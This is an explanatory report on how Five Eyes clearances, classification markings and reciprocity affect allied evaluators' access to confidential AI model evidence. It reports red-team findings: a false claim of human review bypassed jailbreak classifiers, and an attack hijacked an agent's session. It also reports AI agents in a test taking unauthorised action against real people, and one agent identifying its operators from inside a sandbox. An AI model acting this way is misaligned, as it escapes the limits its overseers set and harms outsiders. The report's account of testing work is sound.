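# Security clearances and allied government access to confidential AI model evidence in the Five Eyes countries

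## Who the reviewers are and what a security clearance does

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand each make that decision for their own officials, and the five share intelligence in a partnership called the Five Eyes. Since 2023, several of them have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

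Evaluators at those bodies often need evidence that a company or an agency in another country holds: access to an unreleased model, the developer's internal safety reports, details of its safeguards, or the results of other people's tests. In this report, "confidential model evidence" means any of this material, and an "allied evaluator" is the foreign government's evaluator who asks for it. The problem is most acute for the British. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms with headquarters in the US and China develop most of the strongest models, beyond the reach of UK jurisdiction. An evaluator in London may hold a high clearance and still be unable to get the evidence, because the clearance settles only one of the questions that a US official or developer will ask.

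### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is among the world's largest bodies of its kind. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, which simulates attacks on models. An evaluator can therefore work for one country's government while being a citizen of another country, and a rule about foreign access may depend on either the evaluator's employer or their citizenship.

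UK AISI sits inside central government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that responsibility for the institute would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, though the AI Security Institute's website still gives the old department. Other parts of AI policy went elsewhere. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) found it unclear how much of AI policy the AI minister would oversee day to day.

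None of this gives UK AISI any legal power to make a company share a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and they think it would take legislation to change that. The Commons committee likewise says that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Even when companies cooperate, the institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained, The New York Times reported. A developer's goodwill may also not be enough. According to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews (access resumed after 17 days).

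British ministers have started to seek legal powers over AI companies. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government tabled a new clause to the bill later that month. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to test their platforms. The clause was only a proposal, however, and the Commons committee's report of 18 November still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

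UK AISI holds evidence as well as seeking it. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Sharing findings with allies is also one of its stated aims. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) listed UK AISI's relationships with "counterpart bodies overseas" among the ways the UK would work with partners on AI risks. An American or Australian evaluator who wants UK AISI's unpublished results faces the same access problem that UK AISI faces when it seeks evidence from others.

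The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers predate the change and its older documents use the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it too works through voluntary agreements, and it leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It also coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

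In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified as well as unclassified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part. Tests of the same model can therefore produce some results that are only company secrets and others that are state secrets, and an ally who asks for "the CAISI results" may be asking for either.

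CAISI is also a slightly awkward counterpart for a British evaluator, because its mandate includes representing US interests abroad and guarding American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome and unnecessary. Part of its job is therefore to be wary of what foreign governments want from American companies. That need not stop it from sharing test results, but two institutes that do similar work may not have the same interests.

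CAISI is also much smaller than UK AISI. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. That fits with Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October report by the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior officials there. The sourcing for the move is thin, since one report relies on a White House official and the other on former officials. If the reports are right, an ally may have to send the White House requests that would once have gone to the Commerce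 Department. The end of publication matters more directly, because allies now have to ask for findings they could once have read on a website.

The terms of the US government's own access to models are hard to check from outside. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had not released the text by September. An allied government therefore could not look up whether the framework lets US agencies pass anything on.

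The New York Times reports that Canada and Australia have also formed bodies similar to UK AISI, and that Australia's opened in 2026, the year after Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, travelled there to meet government leaders. Neither had the British institute's access in the spring of 2026. That April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. A Canadian or Australian evaluator who wanted to know more than UK AISI had published would have had to ask Anthropic, the Americans or the British.

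New Zealand is the one Five Eyes country that may not have a dedicated testing body. The newspaper does not include it among the countries with institutes, but a list in a news story may be incomplete. If New Zealand has no such body, its reviewer would have to come from another part of government, and a foreign developer or agency would first want to know which part and on whose authority the reviewer was requesting access.

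### What a clearance leaves undecided

A security clearance is a government's decision about how far to trust a person, made after looking into their background. Governments also classify documents and datasets, marking them to show how much harm their disclosure would do. A person may read information only up to the level of their clearance. Each of the five countries has its own set of levels. Some US intelligence, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information, requires a specific access approval in addition to a clearance.

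"Confidential" is a US government classification level, but companies also use the word to label information they don't want made public. A developer's internal safety report may be extremely sensitive but have no government classification, in which case the developer decides who can read it.

A person with the right clearance level can see a file only if whoever holds the information decides that they also have a need to know, which means that their work requires this particular information. Neither rank nor a higher clearance than the document calls for can replace that need. The decision depends on the person's current task, so it can change from one month to the next while the clearance stays the same.

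Before a foreign reader can see classified US information, an authorised US official must also decide whether it may go to that reader's government. This foreign disclosure decision permits specific information to be shown to a specific government. The marking NOFORN on a document bars its release to any foreign national, while REL TO is followed by a list of the countries that may receive it. Under a further rule, originator control, nobody may pass information on or put it to a new use without the consent of whoever produced it. If a US agency gives UK AISI a report under that rule, UK AISI cannot forward it to the Australian government without the originator's consent, whatever clearances the Australian recipients hold.

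Suppose that CAISI and a US intelligence agency test an unreleased model in a classified facility and write a Secret report on how well it finds software flaws. An evaluator at UK AISI, whose British clearance covers secret material, asks to read it. Her clearance shows the Americans that her own government trusts her, but she must also need the report for her work. If she works on biological misuse, she probably doesn't. If she works on cyberattacks and does need it, the official who holds the report must still refuse her, because it is marked NOFORN. Someone with the authority must first decide to release it to the UK and change the marking, and the intelligence agency must also agree because it supplied one chapter. Permission to read the report would not let her run her own tests on the model, because the developer controls the model and UK AISI cannot demand access to it.

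A REL TO marking that lists the UK allows the report to be shared with the UK government, but not with everyone who works for it. The evaluator's uncleared colleague still may not read the report.

### Two meanings of reciprocity

Reciprocity means that one authority accepts a clearance that another has granted, without repeating the investigation. It is the usual way to avoid duplicating background checks. People use the word both for arrangements between agencies of a single country and for arrangements between countries, and you can infer little about one kind from facts about the other.

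Within a country, reciprocity is mostly administrative. A Commerce Department evaluator who joins a classified test at an Energy Department site needs the Energy Department to accept the clearance she already holds. The same kind of question arises when a British official leaves an intelligence agency for UK AISI (its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency). In each case, both organisations answer to one government, which can instruct them to accept each other's decisions.

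A rule that obliges American agencies to honour one another's clearances does not by itself oblige them to honour a British visitor's, and no common authority can order one country to accept another's clearances. The accepting government did not run the investigation, and the government that did applied its own law and standards. The accepting government receives a security assurance, which is a formal confirmation that a named person or organisation holds a clearance at a stated level. It normally relies on that confirmation because of a general security agreement, a treaty or exchange of notes in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information.

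Some websites that serve the clearance industry make international reciprocity sound just as routine. ClearanceJobs' *Australian Government Security Clearances for Five Eyes Alliance Reciprocity*, an undated explainer from a careers site, says the Five Eyes have reciprocal agreements "to accept each other's vetting processes" for access to classified information. It names no agreement, but it does identify the two agencies that handle transfers for cleared staff of Australia or the US, so even by this account someone has to send the clearance details to the other country.

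If the claim is true of AI testing, an evaluator vetted in London or Canberra is in effect vetted in Washington too, and access then depends on the need to know, the release decision and the developer's consent. But "accept" could mean several things. A government might believe an ally's assurance and still decide case by case whom to admit. An agreement might bind one pair of countries and not another, or it might cover the intelligence staff whom ClearanceJobs mainly discusses but not a civilian at a testing institute. Whether the Five Eyes accept one another's vetting is therefore a separate question from whether that acceptance helps an allied evaluator get access to the evidence, and both have to be answered from the agreements and the rules themselves.

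## Deciding whether the evidence requires a clearance

Much of the evidence that allied evaluators want is unclassified. An evaluator who assumes it is classified may spend months pursuing a clearance she doesn't need, but if she assumes that all of it is only commercially confidential, she may help run a test and then find that she can't take the results back to her own country. She should find out which rules cover the evidence before she asks anyone to release it.

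### A sorting procedure

A request for "access to the model" usually covers the model, documents about its safeguards, the test questions and the results. Each may fall under different rules, so the evaluator should consider them separately and check every row of this table.

| Outcome | Who decides | What the evaluator must have | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government has classified the material | The agency that classified it | A clearance at the right level, a need to know and, for another country's material, a foreign disclosure decision | Unauthorised disclosure may be a crime, and the agency may stop sharing |
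| The inputs are unclassified but the test results become classified | The agency that runs the test or supplies its classified parts | The developer's permission to use the model, plus everything in the row above to see the results | The evaluator does the work and can't report it to her own institute |
| Export controls cover the material | The exporting country's government | A licence, unless the rules exempt her | The developer may break the law by giving her access, whatever her clearance |
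| The material is only company-confidential | The developer | A contract or other agreement with the developer | A leak helps attackers and may end voluntary access, while a needless demand for clearances shuts out good testers |

More than one row can apply to the same item. The developer's consent matters in nearly every case, even when an agency has classified something about the model. (Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download and test them.)

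Export controls are easy to overlook because they depend on who receives the material and can apply even when it isn't secret. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the move chaotic.

If the evaluator can't tell which row applies, she can ask whoever holds the material whether any government has marked it and whether the test will use anything classified. She should ask before she receives the material, because officials can relax needless secrecy later but can't undo a leak.

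### The safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the two institutes material that would have been very useful to an attacker. Anthropic's part concerned its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes received early versions of the classifiers, unprotected models, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, and the specific requests that Anthropic's policies prohibit. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which helped them refine their attacks. They found, for instance, that a false claim that a human had already reviewed the content could get past the classifiers entirely. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure the whole system.

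UK AISI's work with OpenAI began that May and dealt with safeguards against biological misuse. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company provided unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, CAISI could take over the agent's session about half the time.

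Voluntary agreements with each company governed all this access. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and OpenAI describes its own in similar terms. The American agreements date from August 2024, when NIST announced that the US institute would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with the British one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also calls the work voluntary and confirms that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the American institute's part in the work.

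None of the four accounts of the 2025 work mentions a clearance. This is good but not conclusive evidence that none was required, because the accounts don't reproduce the agreements, which could include a clause about vetted staff. Anthropic calls the testers "trusted government red-teamers" but doesn't explain what made them trusted. Still, the natural reading is that the material was company-confidential and the companies decided who could see it.

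According to NIST, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships by May 2026 to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, so the same terms may not apply now.

### The Mythos test of April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. The evaluation reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

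UK AISI also published the test's limitations. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

The published account doesn't give the terms of access or mention a clearance. Anthropic must have agreed to the test, most likely under the same kind of voluntary arrangement as in 2025. The detailed success rates were unclassified, since they were published on a public website. It is harder to know whether all the findings were unclassified, because UK AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, as The New York Times reported. Any unpublished results could have been company secrets, state secrets or some of each.

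### Unclassified models with classified scores

Two months later, the US government set up a process whose results are much more likely to be classified. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities. They had 60 days, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

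The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its abilities meet a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to their first outside partners. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

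A model may therefore be an ordinary commercial product while its score on the government's test is classified. An evaluator in London who tests the same model under an agreement with its developer may reach much the same conclusion as the NSA and publish it, but still have no right to see the NSA's result. The developer may not be able to help her, because it also depends on the NSA to release the assessment. CAISI might have an unclassified report on the same model, so she should specify which agency's results she wants.

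This could eventually affect most leading models. In August a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models, although its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### What the institutes require of their own staff

Job advertisements show what vetting each institute thinks its work needs. The UK's AI Security Institute states on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that vetting varies by role and that some roles need none. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or the right to live in the UK indefinitely. Australians, Canadians and New Zealanders therefore qualify for both kinds of post by citizenship,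 while Americans without such a status would normally qualify only for technical posts.

Residence is often the harder condition to meet. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and the Security Check usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the most thorough of the three, usually requires ten or more. An AI Security Institute advertisement reposted on a jobs board lists about five years for Developed Vetting. The institute's careers page is probably a better guide than the repost, but an applicant should check with whoever is hiring.

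The most informative job advertisement is for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, for which applications closed on 30 September 2026. The team attacks the safeguards of leading models, much as in the 2025 tests, and shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. New staff must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the basic check for government employees. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a CTC, and asks for a higher clearance only in exceptional cases. It could hardly recruit on these terms if details of a company's safeguards required a high clearance.

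CAISI is stricter about citizenship. Its employees must be US citizens and work in person, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026. None of its teams was hiring by then. The available advertisements use the name CAISI, so they probably predate President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign.

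Those advertisements differ on whether a clearance is required. For a post on its cyber team, CAISI required a current Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It gave the same reason in its advertisement for a chemical and biological security lead. But it listed no clearance for a post on the Agent Security team, although the job involved hands-on attacks on AI systems and testing exercises with industry researchers. The requirement seems to depend on whether the job needs classified intelligence, and working with developers does not by itself require a clearance.

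An employer may have other reasons to want cleared staff. A manager may want to be able to move someone onto classified work without waiting for vetting. A team may share offices or computer systems with people who handle secrets. Foreign spies may also be interested in unreleased models, even if no government has classified them. UK AISI doesn't explain why it prefers staff who are eligible for a CTC, so these reasons are guesses. An ally who sees a Top Secret requirement in a CAISI advertisement shouldn't conclude that she needs the equivalent to discuss an unclassified test, though she should expect her American colleague to leave some things out.

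Vetting also does nothing about risks that come from the model. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that AI agents in a routine cyber test in 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In an earlier experiment, an agent in one of the institute's isolated test environments worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the human operators. By October the institute had tightened the security of its tests, but it still had more work to do. A developer deciding whether to send the institute an unreleased model might reasonably care more about those changes than about staff clearances.

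### How much of a review to classify

Speed is one reason to keep a review unclassified. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI's testers about once a week in 2025, Anthropic was in daily contact at critical moments, and OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. That would be much harder if every engineer needed a clearance and every message had to go over a classified network. The Mythos findings also look fast because they came six days after Anthropic's announcement, but UK AISI may have had the model before then. Nobody seems to have run the same review both classified and unclassified, so it is hard to say how much time classification would add.

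Classification also shrinks the pool of people who can do the work. A researcher who moved to London last year can join the Misuse Red Team but would usually not meet the residence requirement for a Security Check. The Federation of American Scientists sees a related problem in the US process, where the lack of outside validation means that nobody with the right expertise can catch the NSA's errors. It proposes that independent research centres with secure facilities and existing Defense Department contracts check the government's standards. That might well improve the assessments, but it would not by itself give allies access to them.

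In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on advanced models, citing national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

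The halt was only partial. CAISI later released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST lists that assessment among its updates. In July, CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber ability. Two reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that Washington is more willing to publish findings about Chinese models than about American ones. If so, allies will have the most trouble getting findings about American models, which matter most to them.

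The case for secrecy is strongest where a test depends on knowledge of weapons. Judging whether a model's instructions for making anthrax would work requires knowing the right answer, and a set of graded answers would itself be a guide to making it. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic reported that it had deployed the classifier on real conversations and would share its approach with other developers. This suggests a company can use government expertise in a safeguard without the government publishing what it knows about weapons.

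Protecting intelligence about adversaries is another good reason for secrecy. CAISI's cyber staff are supposed to match their tests to the methods of real attackers, so a foreign hacking group that read the tests might learn what US agencies know about it. Keeping a threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it.

It is less clear that governments should classify newly found vulnerabilities. Ordinary confidentiality was enough for the ChatGPT Agent flaws, because one company could fix them in a day. A flaw in software that thousands of organisations run may take months to repair, and publishing the details early would help attackers in the meantime. But most engineers who have to repair it probably have no clearance, so classifying the details could delay the repair.

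These arguments support classifying particular test questions, answers and sources, but not access to the model or most work on safeguards. The 2025 tests suggest that governments and companies can do a lot of useful work without classifying either. If an agency puts everything into one report and a single chapter draws on intelligence, an ally may lose access to the unclassified chapters too.

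## Matching clearance levels across the five countries

An allied evaluator who learns that some of the evidence is classified must then find out whether her clearance is high enough to read it. This is harder than it looks because the five countries share terms but don't always use them in the same way. "Confidential" is a current classification in the United States, Canada and New Zealand but is obsolete in the UK and Australia. "Baseline" refers to a standard for checking new staff in the UK and to a clearance in Australia.

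The two tables below match levels that serve roughly the same purpose. The tables have no legal force, because each pair of governments sets its own equivalences by treaty, and a security officer will follow the treaty wherever it differs from them.

### Classifications

| Harm if disclosed | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | TOP SECRET | Top Secret | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |
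| Serious | Secret | SECRET | Secret | SECRET | SECRET |
| Real, but less than serious | Confidential | None since 2014 | Confidential | None since 2018 | CONFIDENTIAL |
| Lower, or mainly to people and companies | Unclassified, though some is Controlled Unclassified Information | OFFICIAL, sometimes with the extra marking SENSITIVE | Protected A, B and C | PROTECTED; OFFICIAL: Sensitive | RESTRICTED; SENSITIVE; IN-CONFIDENCE |

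The top two rows match well. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, a leak of British SECRET material could threaten someone's life or damage the country's security or foreign relations. A leak of TOP SECRET material could cost lives or do "exceptionally grave damage" to British forces. The American definition of Top Secret uses the same phrase.

The levels stop matching at CONFIDENTIAL, which the UK dropped in April 2014 when it cut its system to three tiers. Some material that once had that marking would now count as SECRET and some as OFFICIAL, so the UK has to protect an American Confidential report either more or less strictly than the US does. It normally takes the stricter option and handles the report as SECRET. Reading an American document of fairly low sensitivity in the UK can therefore require a full British clearance.

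Mismatched levels can also restrict access too much. British staff can read OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material without any clearance, even though the marking looks equivalent to US Confidential. If CAISI stored a British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report as Confidential, it would shut out uncleared American colleagues whom the British were willing to include.

"Protected" also means different things in Canada and Australia. In Canada it covers information whose release would harm a person or an organisation rather than the national interest, and Canadians don't call it classified. If a developer gave the Canadian government the design of its safeguards, officials might well mark it Protected B. Australia's PROTECTED is the lowest of three security classifications, and regular access to it requires a clearance. An Australian recipient who treated the Canadian document as PROTECTED because the names match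 would restrict it more than Canada had asked.

### Personnel clearances

| What it roughly opens | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government work (not a clearance) | Suitability check | Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Reliability status | Employer's own screening | Employer's own screening |
| Places, people and information at risk from terrorists | No direct match | Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | No direct match | No direct match | No direct match |
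| Classified material below Secret | Confidential | No separate clearance | Secret clearance | Baseline (up to PROTECTED) | CONFIDENTIAL |
| Secret | Secret | Security Check (SC) | Secret clearance | Negative Vetting 1 | SECRET |
| Secret, for certain exposed posts | No direct match | Enhanced SC (eSC) | No direct match | No direct match | No direct match |
| Top Secret | Top Secret | Developed Vetting (DV) | Top Secret clearance | Negative Vetting 2 | TOP SECRET |
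| The most restricted intelligence | Top Secret plus SCI access | DV, or enhanced DV (eDV) for a few posts | Top Secret, or Enhanced Top Secret at some agencies | Positive Vetting, which TOP SECRET-Privileged Access is replacing | TOP SECRET SPECIAL |

The UK column follows *National security vetting*, the British government's guide to clearance levels, last updated in September 2024. The government introduced Level 1B, a newer version of the CTC, in October 2022 as part of a plan to overhaul vetting. The Cabinet Office abandoned the plan in 2024, as Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* reported, but Level 1B remains.

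An evaluator can't apply for a British clearance herself. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* explains that a sponsor, usually the employer, must first confirm that the role needs one, and that the sponsor then owns the clearance. If the evaluator leaves UK AISI for a university, she can't simply take her clearance with her and present it to US authorities.

### The US and UK levels compared

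**Below Secret.** Britain's Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions (those a person must still disclose by law). It gives access to OFFICIAL material. Someone with only the BPSS may also see SECRET assets under supervision, with written authorisation from the security team, but this is exceptional according to the British guide.

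The CTC adds a security questionnaire and checks of spent convictions, the employer's own records and Security Service (MI5) files. Investigators interview the applicant only if something worries them or MI5 recommends it, and they don't check credit history. The CTC is partly meant to protect information "of value to terrorists", which may be why UK AISI prefers members of its Misuse Red Team to be eligible for it. But a CTC gives no general access to SECRET material, so a team member with only the BPSS and a CTC has no equivalent to a US Secret clearance.

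The CTC is also not equivalent to the American Confidential clearance, although both come directly below Secret. The US government investigates applicants for Confidential and Secret in the same way, including a credit check, and the two clearances differ only in what the holder may read.

**Secret and SC** are a close match. The SC adds a check with a credit reference agency to everything in the CTC, and the applicant fills in a separate financial questionnaire if the results raise concerns. Interviews are again the exception. The American Secret process likewise relies mostly on a long questionnaire and searches of criminal, credit and government records, with an interview if those raise concerns.

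The access each clearance allows differs more. A UK SC holder has long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET assets, and may also have occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET ones. A US Secret clearance includes no standing permission for TOP SECRET access, though American officials can decide to grant temporary access to a higher level.

**Enhanced SC.** The UK uses the eSC for a limited set of posts, including some that involve SECRET codeword material (information the government keeps in a restricted compartment) and some overseas jobs that expose the holder to spies. The holder gets regular uncontrolled access to SECRET and occasional controlled access to TOP SECRET, which is nearly the same access as an ordinary SC gives. The checks are much more thorough and include a detailed interview, a full review of personal finances and an internet questionnaire. In the American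 system the holder would normally count as Secret, and a form that records only the clearance level would not reflect the extra checks.

**Top Secret and DV.** At this level, both countries no longer rely mainly on records and also interview people. A DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, drug use, political views, foreign travel and hobbies. The applicant brings three months of bank and credit card statements, among many other things. Investigators review the combined assets and debts of the applicant and any spouse or partner, and interview referees. For an American Top Secret clearance, investigators interview the applicant and people who know them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists friends, neighbours, supervisors and co-workers.

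DV allows frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET assets. The UK also requires it for some foreign material, so an evaluator whose British reports are all SECRET might still need DV to work with US material.

**SCI and codeword material.** In the UK, any access to TOP SECRET codeword material requires DV. In the US, access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) requires a Top Secret clearance and approval for each compartment. DV is therefore a reasonable match for the vetting behind SCI access, but a DV holder who already reads British codeword material still needs American approval for each US compartment.

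Enhanced DV adds questions about family and travel and an interview with the applicant's supervisor, and only a small number of sponsors can request it. The investigation is deeper, but it doesn't give the holder permission to read compartmented material either, so an American official would be wrong to take "enhanced" to mean "DV plus SCI."

None of the British levels includes a polygraph test in its published list of checks. Some US intelligence agencies require their own recruits to take one, with questions about crime, drugs, espionage and lies on the security forms, and some also require a psychological or medical examination. An agency that requires the polygraph for its own staff may regard someone with British Developed Vetting (DV) as less thoroughly vetted, even where it has to accept the British level. The scientific evidence for the polygraph is weak, though, so it isn't clear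 that it makes American vetting more reliable.

### Citizenship and years of residence

The US grants full clearances only to its own citizens. An agency that badly needs a foreigner's expertise can issue a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and covers only specified material. The UK has no blanket citizenship requirement, so a foreigner on UK AISI's technical staff can apply for SC clearance if the post needs it.

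An American official can assume that a colleague with a US Secret clearance is a US citizen, but can't assume that a visitor with a UK Security Check (SC) clearance is British. The two levels still match, though the visitor may be refused under other rules because of their nationality.

Britain, however, has stricter residence rules than the United States. It usually requires at least ten years of UK residence for DV and two for SC, although employers other than UK AISI often require five for SC. Most of the checks are searches of British records, which contain little about someone who has just arrived. Applicants for American clearances give about ten years of personal history on a questionnaire, but there is no minimum period of US residence. Long stays abroad tend to slow the investigation.

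For a testing institute that recruits worldwide, this matters more than small differences in the checks. An American researcher who moved to London three years ago could probably get SC but would probably be refused DV, however clean her record. If she had stayed in the United States, she could have held a Top Secret clearance by now.

### Reviews, restrictions and who decides

The US has replaced scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to new entries. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, states in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the main investigating agency stopped scheduled reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

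The UK still sets dates for formal reviews. SC is due for review after ten years, or seven for staff of contractors without a company security clearance, and DV after seven. Departments can review sooner, and holders must report changes in their personal circumstances. Even so, an American official assessing an SC from 2018 may be relying on checks that nobody has formally repeated since.

At a recent meeting with officials, ClearanceJobs reported, contractors complained that an unresolved alert under American continuous vetting can stop a person from moving to a new programme, with no deadline for settling it. Such an alert might delay an American evaluator's move to a British institute even if her clearance is still valid.

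A clearance can also come with conditions. *Lord Mandelson* (2026), a UK Parliament written question about the former British ambassador to Washington, cites guidance for applicants under which DV may be awarded outright, with aftercare (continued monitoring), or with caveats or restrictions. The government declined to say which applied to Peter Mandelson. An American security officer who is told that a British official has DV should therefore also ask about restrictions.

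UK Security Vetting does not always make the final decision. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told MPs in April 2026 that departments are accountable for appointments and for managing vetting risks, according to the parliamentary record republished in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026). The prime minister had just ordered a review of DV under Sir Adrian Fulford, which would include cases where departments may have overridden the vetting agency's recommendation. The government published the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) on 1 June. The Americans are therefore relying on a British department's judgement as well as the investigators' work, though this does not make DV a weak clearance.

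British ministers are a special case because the UK doesn't normally vet elected politicians. If an American agency asks for the clearance level of everyone who will read its report on a model, the minister responsible for AI may not have one.

### How a wrong match goes wrong

Suppose an evaluator from UK AISI holds SC clearance and asks to join a two-week American test of an unreleased model's hacking ability. The test plan is Secret, and an annex about a foreign hacking group is Top Secret. The British have confirmed her clearance, the Americans have agreed to release both documents to the UK, and she needs both for her work. Her SC should be treated as equivalent to US Secret, so she may read the plan but has no general right to the annex.

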